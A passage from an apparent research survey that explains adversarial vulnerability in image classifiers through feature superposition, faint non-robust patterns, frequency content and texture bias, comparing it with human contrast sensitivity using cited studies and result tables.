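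In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small artificial networks that had fewer dimensions than features to represent. The networks often stored the extra features in directions that were not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with one another. Real classifiers face a similar shortage of dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet labels from only 512 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

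The price is interference. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length 1. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over all other features i.

The first term is the feature itself. The rest is interference, which would be zero if the directions were perpendicular. A network can cancel small amounts of interference by subtracting a constant (the bias) and replacing negative results with zero (the ReLU).

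### A worked example

Suppose a toy network has 100 input values, each the strength of one feature, and represents the features as 100 directions spread evenly over 20 dimensions. How far can a small change to the inputs move the output for feature j, before the bias and the ReLU are applied?

The output for feature j changes by 1 for each unit of change in its own input, and by the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ for each unit of change in input i. The first step in finding the total effect is to add up the squares of these overlaps. Each of the 100 feature directions has length 1, so their squared lengths add up to 100. If the directions are spread evenly, each of the 20 perpendicular axes gets an equal share of this total, 100/20 = 5, and so does any other direction, including that of feature j. The squared overlaps with feature j therefore add up to 5, of which feature j itself accounts for 1 and the other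 99 features for 4.

If the attacker has an L2 budget of ε, the best change is proportional to the overlaps, and it moves the output by √5 × ε, or about 2.2ε. Without overlap, only the feature's own input affects the output, so the best change moves it by ε.

An attacker who can change each input by up to ε can change all 100 by the full ε, choosing each sign to match the overlap. The output then moves by ε times the sum of the sizes of the overlaps. If the squares of the feature's overlaps with the other 99 add up to 4, their sizes add up to at most √(99 × 4) = 19.9. Adding 1 for the feature's own input gives a maximum movement of about 21ε. Reaching it requires each of the 99 overlaps to be about 0.2 in size. The movement is smallest, 5ε, when the features fall into 20 groups of five that share a direction exactly.

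On an ordinary input, three other features might be present at full strength, each with an overlap of 0.2. Together they add at most 0.6 to the output, which a bias of −0.6 cancels. But an attacker who changes each of the other 99 inputs by only 0.05 adds 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, which is too much for the bias to cancel. The network then responds to a feature that is absent.

This is the same kind of sum as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, but here overlap determines which inputs affect the output. An attacker who changes pixels must also reach the features through the earlier layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that these layers help the attacker, because each one passes its false activations to the next, where they cause more interference.

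### Toy networks with more or less overlap

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on 30 networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then restore them. They varied the sparsity of the training inputs, since sparser inputs lead to more superposition. They then changed each input by up to a tenth of the average input length, in the direction that most increased the restoration error. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same effect with a different attack. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that vulnerability in that earlier experiment more than tripled as superposition formed.

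Changing sparsity is a slightly awkward way to control superposition because it also changes the inputs. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of superposition's effect on vulnerability, since an input with fewer active features should be harder to attack. They also trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks at the same sparsity. In the pair they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

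The amount of superposition does not fully explain a network's vulnerability, though. Vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Robust networks were also often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which arrangement produces which attack. In their toy classifier, a linear layer compresses the evidence for several labels into fewer dimensions, and another layer computes the scores. The L2 change that most favours label k over label j is proportional to

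Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where E holds the weights of the first layer and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which the second layer reads the two labels. Evidence for any label whose direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ is part of the attack, even if that label has nothing to do with j or k. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random directions scored about 0).

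When the layer had as many dimensions as there were labels, the overlap disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The researchers also added labels while keeping the number of dimensions fixed, and accuracy under attack fell steadily. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable to attack.

### Evidence from real classifiers

Nobody can yet identify all the features of a real network or control how much they overlap, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to compare ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that these candidates match the features that the first network stores.

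A sparse autoencoder rebuilt the activations of more robust ResNet18s more accurately with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations should be easier to rebuild when a network stores fewer features. They also found that attacked images activated more candidate features than clean ones. At the last stage, repeated attacks raised the average number from 126 to 351, while single-step attacks raised it only to 128. Interference would produce such an increase, but unusual images might activate more candidate features for other reasons, and the comparison included only clean and attacked images.

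Rebuilding error measures superposition only indirectly, and Gorton and Lewis concede that they could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18. They showed that robustness training changes the error, but not that changing superposition makes a real network more robust. They say they know of no other explanation for the lower error. Shi and colleagues object that the measure has untested confounds.

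In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training of GPT-2, a small language model, reduced the error in rebuilding its activations by 2.65% and concentrated more of their variation in a few directions. This concentration could explain the lower error, because such activations could be easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped as much as before.

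Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to count features more directly. They measured each candidate's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and calculated

F = exp(−the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four candidates with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. More superposition means a higher F for the same number of neurons.

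Adversarial training sometimes lowers F and sometimes raises it, which suggests that robustness does not require less superposition. In tasks with ten labels, it often lowered F, by up to 60%. In tasks with two labels, it raised F, at most doubling it. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. This growth was weaker in narrower networks and disappeared at a quarter of the usual width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't.

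This contradicts the simple prediction, though F depends on how well the autoencoder finds the real features. F also measures only the number of features, not how their directions overlap, and results from the toy networks suggest that both matter.

Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by looking only at the last layer, where each label's direction is part of the weights. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and inserted a narrow layer before the scores. When an attack turned a truck into a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlap between label directions and compared the predictions with the actual effects of the pixel changes. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

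| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Overlap thus predicts what an attack looks like when the layer is very narrow, but it is less clear that overlap makes the attack possible. Shi and colleagues note that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. The classifiers with ten dimensions for ten labels had little overlap in that layer and were still easy to fool, so something else must make them vulnerable, possibly overlap in earlier layers or faint features in the photographs.

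### Overlap in the network or patterns in the data

Two artificial tasks show that either explanation can hold without the other. In the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is real evidence for one label, and the network becomes vulnerable only when it has to represent that evidence in shared dimensions. In the task with 10,000 faint cues by Tsipras and colleagues, a single weighted sum is vulnerable even though its one output has no other output to overlap with. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

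The two accounts explain transfer differently. If the cause lies in the data, two networks need only have learned the same faint patterns for an attack to transfer. If the cause is superposition, they must also have arranged their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which features tended to occur together in the training inputs. When features occurred independently, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the features, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred. The arrangement depends on the data, so even if superposition is the cause, the training photographs would determine much of what networks have in common.

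If superposition is the main cause, a wider network should help because it has more room to represent features separately. Faint patterns that are useful for classifying images would still be useful at any width.

The superposition account has more difficulty explaining the results of relabelled training. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from adversarial images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they offer no experiment. Suppose "dog" overlaps with several unrelated features in the old network, and an attack strengthens all of them to produce the label "dog". A new network could learn to link those features to "dog", but this would not help it recognise real dogs, which don't have them. Goh's mixtures of robust and fragile features have the same problem. Interference fits Nakkiran's perturbations better, since those hardly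 ever transfer.

Both accounts can hold if networks learn faint features from the photographs and then store them in overlapping directions. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. To test this, Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 faint ones, multiplied by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped all 70 faint features and kept all 30 strong ones at all four levels of sparsity.

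The experiment's design made this result likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 at the highest sparsity, while no faint feature could exceed 0.2. An attacker could overwhelm any faint feature, so storing one helped the network little. The network's task was to restore its input, so there were also no labels for the faint features to predict. The experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that real classifiers work this way.

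The direct test would be to reduce overlap between features in a real classifier and then test how vulnerable it is to attack. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which studies how to make the features of language models more nearly perpendicular, leaves the effect on adversarial vulnerability for later work. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

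### What saliency maps show

A saliency map is a common way to explain a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to the image's pixels. A pixel appears brighter if a small change to it would change the score more. Attackers use a similar gradient to alter images so that the classifier mislabels them.

Mouton and colleagues show such maps for a CT slice of a right kidney. The map of an ordinary classifier looks almost like noise and changes markedly after a small adversarial perturbation. The map of an adversarially trained classifier concentrates on anatomy relevant to the kidney and stays stable. This is one example, but Stevinson and colleagues cite several studies, including the one by Tsipras and colleagues, that found more meaningful gradients in adversarially trained networks.

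Either account could explain the noise. If a classifier relies on faint patterns spread over the whole image, its gradient will be spread out too. If its features overlap, the gradient for "kidney" will include traces of features that have nothing to do with kidneys.

Gradients also exaggerate the importance of faint patterns. In the earlier example, the visible cue has a weight of 4 and the faint one has a weight of 800, so a saliency map would make the faint cue 200 times as bright. But a typical faint cue adds only four times as much to the score as a typical visible one (16 compared with 4). The map shows how sensitive the classifier is to a cue, not how much the cue contributed to the decision. A noisy map is therefore weak evidence that a decision depended mostly on noise-like patterns.

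### Readable or faithful

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a faithful explanation has to include whatever the classifier used. An ordinary classifier uses non-robust features, so an explanation that people find clear must have left those out. Smoothing a saliency map until it outlines the animal makes it easier to read by hiding some of the evidence the classifier relied on. On this view, researchers who want explanations that are both readable and faithful have to change how they train the classifier.

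The argument is convincing against methods that only tidy up the picture. Applied to all explanations, it assumes that people can't understand what they can't see. A person may fail to notice a faint regular pattern in a photograph but understand a description of it, or recognise it once a program has amplified it. Whether this works for most non-robust features depends on why people miss them, because it is easier to compensate for poor eyesight than to explain a pattern that combines thousands of pixels with no simple rule.

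Faithfulness also comes in degrees. In some relabelling experiments, the new classifier relied more on visible content than on the perturbations, so an explanation in terms of visible content would have covered much of what it did. Elimadi's study of GPT-2 shows how the length of an explanation can depend on the accuracy required. The task was to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence, and Elimadi looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced the model's behaviour to a given degree:

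| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model has 32,491 connections. In the ordinary model, about 3% of them reproduced 85% of the behaviour, but reproducing 95% took about half of them. The robust model was easier to explain only when the explanation had to be very accurate. Language models may differ from image classifiers here. Even a small set of connections isn't necessarily understandable to people, but a short, incomplete explanation can still be useful if it includes a measure of how much it leaves out.

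Superposition suggests another way around the conflict. If a gradient looks like noise because readable features overlap, separating the features could produce an explanation that is both readable and faithful. Gorton and Lewis therefore see robustness and interpretability as closely aligned goals. But sparse autoencoders often don't separate features reliably. *Superposition Without Interference?* points out that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often find substantially different features. Shi and colleagues add that a candidate feature may have a clear description in words even if the network doesn't use it. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the output.

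Adversarial training makes the maps more readable, but Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't simply because robust networks have fewer features. The researchers speculate that robust networks may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features closer to those people use.

Adversarial training also produces a different classifier, so a clear map from the robust kidney classifier explains that classifier's decision, not the ordinary one's. A hospital that wants the clearer explanation has to use the robust classifier, which is less accurate on ordinary images. Mouton and colleagues consider it unclear whether doctors would accept this trade-off, and suggest asking them in realistic clinical settings.

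## Which fine detail and texture the classifier uses

Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers learn from faint patterns, but did not show what those patterns look like. They may be fine detail, meaning differences in brightness from pixel to pixel that are too small for people to notice. Researchers test this by splitting pictures into a coarse part and a fine part and checking which part a classifier responds to. Texture is a different case, because people see it clearly but rarely use it to recognize objects.

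### Coarse and fine parts of an image

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its large areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and carry the fine detail. Take a row of four grey pixels with values of 103, 97, 53 and 47. It is the sum of an average and two waves:

| Pattern | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
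|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Slow wave | +25 | +25 | −25 | −25 |
| Fast wave | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |

The average and the slow wave add up to the coarse part, 100, 100, 50 and 50, and the fast wave is the fine part. A person sees a light half and a dark half with or without the fine part. A classifier with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 gets a sum of 12 from the full row and 0 from the coarse part, so its answer depends on the fine part. An attacker who moves each value by four brightness steps can lower the sum by 16, from 12 to −4.

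For a whole picture, the transform produces a grid of wave strengths with the slowest waves at the centre. To get the coarse part, researchers choose a radius, set every entry outside it to zero and transform the grid back into a picture. To get the fine part, they set the entries inside the radius to zero instead. On a 32 × 32 picture, a radius of 12 puts about 44% of the entries in the coarse part. The radius doesn't mark the limit of human vision.

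Fine detail in natural photographs is usually faint, because the power of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power.

### Labels from detail that people barely see

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents eight CIFAR-10 test pictures, each split into a coarse part and a fine part at a frequency radius of 12. To people, the coarse parts look almost the same as the originals, and the fine parts show almost nothing. A ResNet18 labelled the originals and the fine parts correctly but got the coarse parts wrong. Because the researchers selected these eight pictures, the results show that a classifier can depend on fine detail but don't establish that it usually does.

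They conclude from such cases that if a network labels a picture correctly but mislabels its coarse part, deleting the fine part is a successful attack. The network is therefore not robust to changes of that size on that picture.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only one part of each picture and tested them on whole pictures. Guessing would score 10%.

| Radius | Trained on the coarse part | Trained on the fine part |
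|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All these networks reached at least 93% accuracy on their own training pictures. What they learned from fine detail was nearly useless on whole pictures. But whole pictures also contain strong coarse patterns that were absent during training, and those could have masked a faint but useful signal.

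Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) by filtering the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures. With 1,000 labels to choose from, their ImageNet classifiers reached over 50% accuracy on fine detail that is nearly invisible to people. The researchers had to amplify this detail to show it in print. Classifiers trained and tested on only the coarsest part, in which photographs look like globs of colour, still reached over 30%. The fine detail and the coarsest part therefore both contain a lot of information about the label.

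Networks learn coarse patterns before fine detail, though. Wang and colleagues tracked how well a network labelled the coarse parts of its training pictures during training. After one pass through the pictures, it got about 40% right at a radius of 4. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise pictures one by one, it learned almost nothing from the coarse parts at that radius. They conjecture that coarse patterns come first because people assigned the labels, which makes coarse content a more dependable guide to the label than fine detail.

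### Surface statistics

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) had earlier asked whether networks learn what objects are or only the statistics of the pictures, such as the typical strength of each frequency. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. One kept only the frequencies within a radius of 11, and the other deleted about a tenth of all frequencies, chosen at random but the same for every picture. The objects are still easy to recognise in the examples they print, though they did not test this with participants.

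They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the error rates.

| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Coarse test | Random-deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Coarse | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random deletion | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap between two tests of the same network was 28 percentage points. A 92-layer network gave similar results, so depth made little difference. On SVHN, a set of photographed digits, the gaps followed the same pattern but never exceeded 8 points.

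The network trained only on coarse pictures made just 1.1 points more errors on unfiltered pictures than the network trained on them. Fine detail was thus almost unnecessary for accuracy in this experiment, yet a network that had it during training came to depend on it. (The networks of Wang and colleagues lost more, about ten points at a radius of 12, but they were less accurate to begin with.)

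Jo and Bengio conclude that networks learn surface regularities instead of concepts. Training on all three versions of the pictures reduced the gap to 1.9 points, which suggests that the dependence comes largely from the choice of training pictures. They call this robustness superficial and expect some other alteration to cause a new gap, but they did not test this.

### Sensitivity across the spectrum

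Classifiers can also be fragile to changes coarser than fine detail. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test picture, repeating the test for every frequency, and found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The waves were large enough to see, with an L2 size of 4, eight times the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used on the same pictures.

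The way a classifier is trained changes which frequencies reduce its accuracy. Researchers tested classifiers trained in four ways on pictures with 15 types of artificial defects, including impulse noise, which is mostly fine detail, and fog, which is mostly coarse. One of the four training methods, AutoAugment, uses a learned mixture of image transformations.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Impulse noise | Fog |
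|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 54.3% | 90.0% |
| With random noise | 93.7% | 83.1% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 68.8% | 72.6% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 85.6% | 94.6% |

Training with random noise and adversarial training both made the networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns, which fog disturbs. AutoAugment improved accuracy on both noisy and foggy images, so a network can improve on one without getting worse on the other.

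Frequency alone doesn't predict which image changes will lower a network's accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more resistant to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog and this noise differ only in how their waves line up, which the strength at each frequency doesn't measure.

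Yin and colleagues also measured the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. Projected gradient descent against an ordinary network produced changes spread fairly evenly over the whole spectrum. These changes look fine-grained compared with photographs, which are mostly coarse. The changes produced against an adversarially trained network were mostly coarse, much like photographs. Yin and colleagues use these results to explain why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, fails as a defense. Based on the single-wave tests, they expect that an attacker limited to low frequencies would find errors easily, but they didn't run such an attack.

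An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They smoothed the filters in a network's first layer so that it responded less to fine detail. Under an attack limited to changes of about 8/255, smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to only 8.6%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% accuracy under the same attack.

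"Non-robust" and "high-frequency" therefore mean different things. Frequency is how quickly a pattern varies, whereas a pattern is non-robust if an attacker can easily reverse it. The two properties often coincide because fine detail is usually faint, and Goh found in an analysis of trucks and frogs that finer patterns were less robust. But if the slow wave in the four-pixel row had a strength of 3 instead of 25, it would be as easy to reverse as the fast one, despite being coarse. A zebra's stripes are fairly fine but have too much contrast for a tiny change to erase.

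### The leopard-print sofa

A tiny perturbation is usually too weak to remove texture, so a classifier can rely on robust features and still classify images by texture, which people would not do.

In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears*, Khurshudov (2015) was impressed that a network could tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, then noticed that their coats differ. A jaguar has large rosettes with a spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots. He gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which labelled it as a big cat. Several commercial services also failed, some only after he rotated the picture by 90 degrees.

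His explanation is that identifying leopards by their spots works on nearly every training photograph. A leopard's outline changes with its pose, but the spots are visible from any side, and spotted sofas are rare. If 99 pictures show leopards and one shows a spotted sofa, a classifier that always answers "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time. Adding sofas to the training set would fix this case but not the next object with an unexpected pattern. The sofa is a single example, but later experiments tested the idea systematically.

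### A classifier that sees only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that can't use the overall shape of an object. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that examines an image in small square patches. It computes a score for every label from each patch separately, then averages the scores:

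score of label i = average over all patches of (wᵢ·f(patch)),

where f(patch) is a list of 2,048 feature values and wᵢ holds the weights for label i. The average is the same wherever the patches lie, so the network ignores their arrangement. Five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the BagNet's top five labels included the correct one 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet's. With 33 × 33 patches, each about 2% of the picture, this rose to 87.6%. For the tench, a large fish, the most useful patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

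Patches are thus enough for high accuracy, but ordinary networks might still use overall shape. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks behave like patch-based ones. They scrambled photographs in a way that keeps local texture but destroys the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder. VGG-16 also treated parts of a picture more than 30 pixels apart almost independently. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so older networks resemble patch-based ones most closely.

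### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* describes a 2018 experiment that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. One picture showed a cat with elephant skin, and a ResNet-50 labeled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Ten people also saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose a category. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

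The usual summary is the shape share,

shape share = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

where N(shape) and N(texture) count the answers that match the picture's shape and its texture. Answers that match neither drop out. The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To find out whether the network design or the training set was responsible, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. They trained networks on the original and repainted sets and tested them on new pictures of the same kind. The table shows how often the right label was among a network's top five guesses.

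| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches were no longer enough to identify the repainted images. Training ResNet-50 on these images raised the share of its decisions that followed shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either, and ordinary photographs lead it towards texture. Training on the repainted images also made the network more resistant to most distortions, but not to blur, perhaps because it had come to rely on sharp edges. Edges are part of an object's shape but consist largely of high frequencies, so shape and texture don't correspond to coarse and fine detail.

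### What conflict pictures measure

Later critics doubt that the shape share measures a general preference. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that style transfer doesn't control how visible each cue is. In one picture, an elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable, while in others the texture is unclear. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's shape share of 95.9% may therefore partly reflect textures they couldn't identify.

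The ratio also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape share, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. Training can therefore raise the share just by making a network worse at recognising texture.

Restricting the answers to a few categories is also a flaw, but it makes the preference for texture look weaker. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21%. With restricted answers, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. By these averages, shape made up 16% of the answers that matched either shape or texture in the open test, and 40% in the restricted one.

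Kim and colleagues made new pictures that each contain one clear cue, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. Convolutional networks got 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures right. They still did better on texture, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different categories.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes another problem. In the original conflict pictures, the texture covers the background as well as the object. Removing it from the background raised the networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did, although the shapes hadn't changed. A network can therefore score higher without recognising shape any better, because it has less texture to respond to or suppresses texture better.

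*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* tests people and networks on pictures with shape, texture or colour removed, rather than on conflict pictures, and measures how much worse they do. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part, and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Kim and colleagues object that this test doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

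The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. A 33 × 33 pixel patch can contain fur, but it can also contain a flamingo's beak, which was one of the BagNet's main cues. Brendel and Bethge's results show that a network can classify many images correctly from local evidence alone, whether that evidence counts as texture or as local shape. There is stronger evidence that older networks neglect the overall arrangement of an object than that they prefer texture as such.

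### Texture in unaltered photographs

Conflict pictures also contain far more misplaced texture than ordinary photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, therefore looked for the effect of texture in real photographs. They gave a classifier artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" or "honeycombed", and recorded which object labels each texture received. A texture and a label got a high association score if the texture usually led to that label and other textures rarely did. The classifier labelled more than 25,000 of these pictures as objects with over 96% confidence.

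Hoak and colleagues identified the texture in a photograph by comparing the classifier's output for the photograph with its typical output for each texture and taking the closest match. On ImageNet validation photographs, accuracy differed by up to 66% between those with the usual texture for their label and those with another texture. In ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel, over 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the usual one for their true label.

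The method is partly circular. If a classifier labels a photograph "honeycomb", its output will resemble the one it gives for honeycomb textures, so the method will tend to find a honeycomb texture whatever caused the mistake. As a check on the method, ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for photographs from the validation set. They agreed with the method more than 90% of the time for "hairy" and "fluffy", but only 13% of the time for "cobwebbed", which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The 90% figure for ImageNet-A is therefore suggestive but doesn't establish that texture caused the errors.

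### Current vision and vision-language models

The 2018 results that showed a strong preference for texture came from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. In more recent measurements, the preference varies with the kind of training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still rely mainly on texture in small conflict pictures, while encoders also trained with language rely markedly more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which also learn what images look like, favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. Its results differ widely from one object to another, so a single average can be misleading. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on how human vision develops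 shifts models towards shape. It uses the same shape share that Kim and colleagues criticise, but takes the median over categories.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have a different difficulty with texture. People judge the slant of a surface partly from how its texture changes across the picture, and their errors vary smoothly with the slant. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested several families of vision-language models on this task. The models gave only a few answers, such as 0 or 45 degrees, which hardly depended on the actual slant. Additional training on the task reduced the problem but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models may encode the slant but fail to express it in words. The test covered only the geometry of surfaces, so it does not show whether these models use shape or texture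 to name an object.

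## What human vision discards, and whether people see what the classifier sees

People may miss the pattern behind a classifier's label because it is too faint or too fine for their eyes, or they may see it but ignore it when they name the object, as they do with the leopard print on a sofa. Human vision discards information at every stage between the eye and the recognition of an object, and a classifier discards different information. Several research groups have shown people images computed to mislead classifiers, to find out how much human vision and classifiers have in common. The groups reached different answers, largely because they asked people different questions.

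### How faint and how fine a pattern can be

Contrast measures how much the light and dark parts of a pattern differ. If the lightest part gives off an amount of light L₁ and the darkest part L₂, the contrast is

(L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂).

Black and white stripes have a contrast close to 100%, and a blank wall has a contrast of 0%. The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a pattern, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold. A person whose threshold is 1% has a sensitivity of 100.

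Many tests use gratings, which are patches of soft-edged stripes. The software in *Precision and Normative Values of a New Computerized Chart for Contrast Sensitivity Testing* shows gratings that are upright or tilted to one side, and sets each new contrast based on the person's last answer. It tests five levels of fineness, from 1.5 to 18 cycles per degree. A cycle is one light stripe plus one dark stripe, and a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

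Plotting sensitivity against fineness gives the contrast sensitivity curve, which looks like an upside-down U. In *Visual contrast sensitivity in patients with impairment of functional independence after stroke*, healthy people and stroke patients were both most sensitive to stripes of 2.5 cycles per degree and less sensitive to much broader or finer ones. Researchers call the curve a window of visibility because people can see patterns that fall inside it (*How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*). The curve combines limits from the whole visual system, from the optics of the eye to the neurons of the cortex (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*).

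The visibility of a pattern depends on more than how fine it is. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted a single formula to measurements from 18 studies. The formula also accounts for the background's brightness and colour, and for the pattern's size, flicker rate and distance from the centre of gaze. Age and glare lower sensitivity. Using both eyes raises it to √(S₁² + S₂²) for eyes with sensitivities S₁ and S₂, so two equally good eyes are about 1.4 times as sensitive as one. No single budget can therefore separate visible changes from invisible ones for every viewer, screen and picture.

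### One brightness step against the threshold

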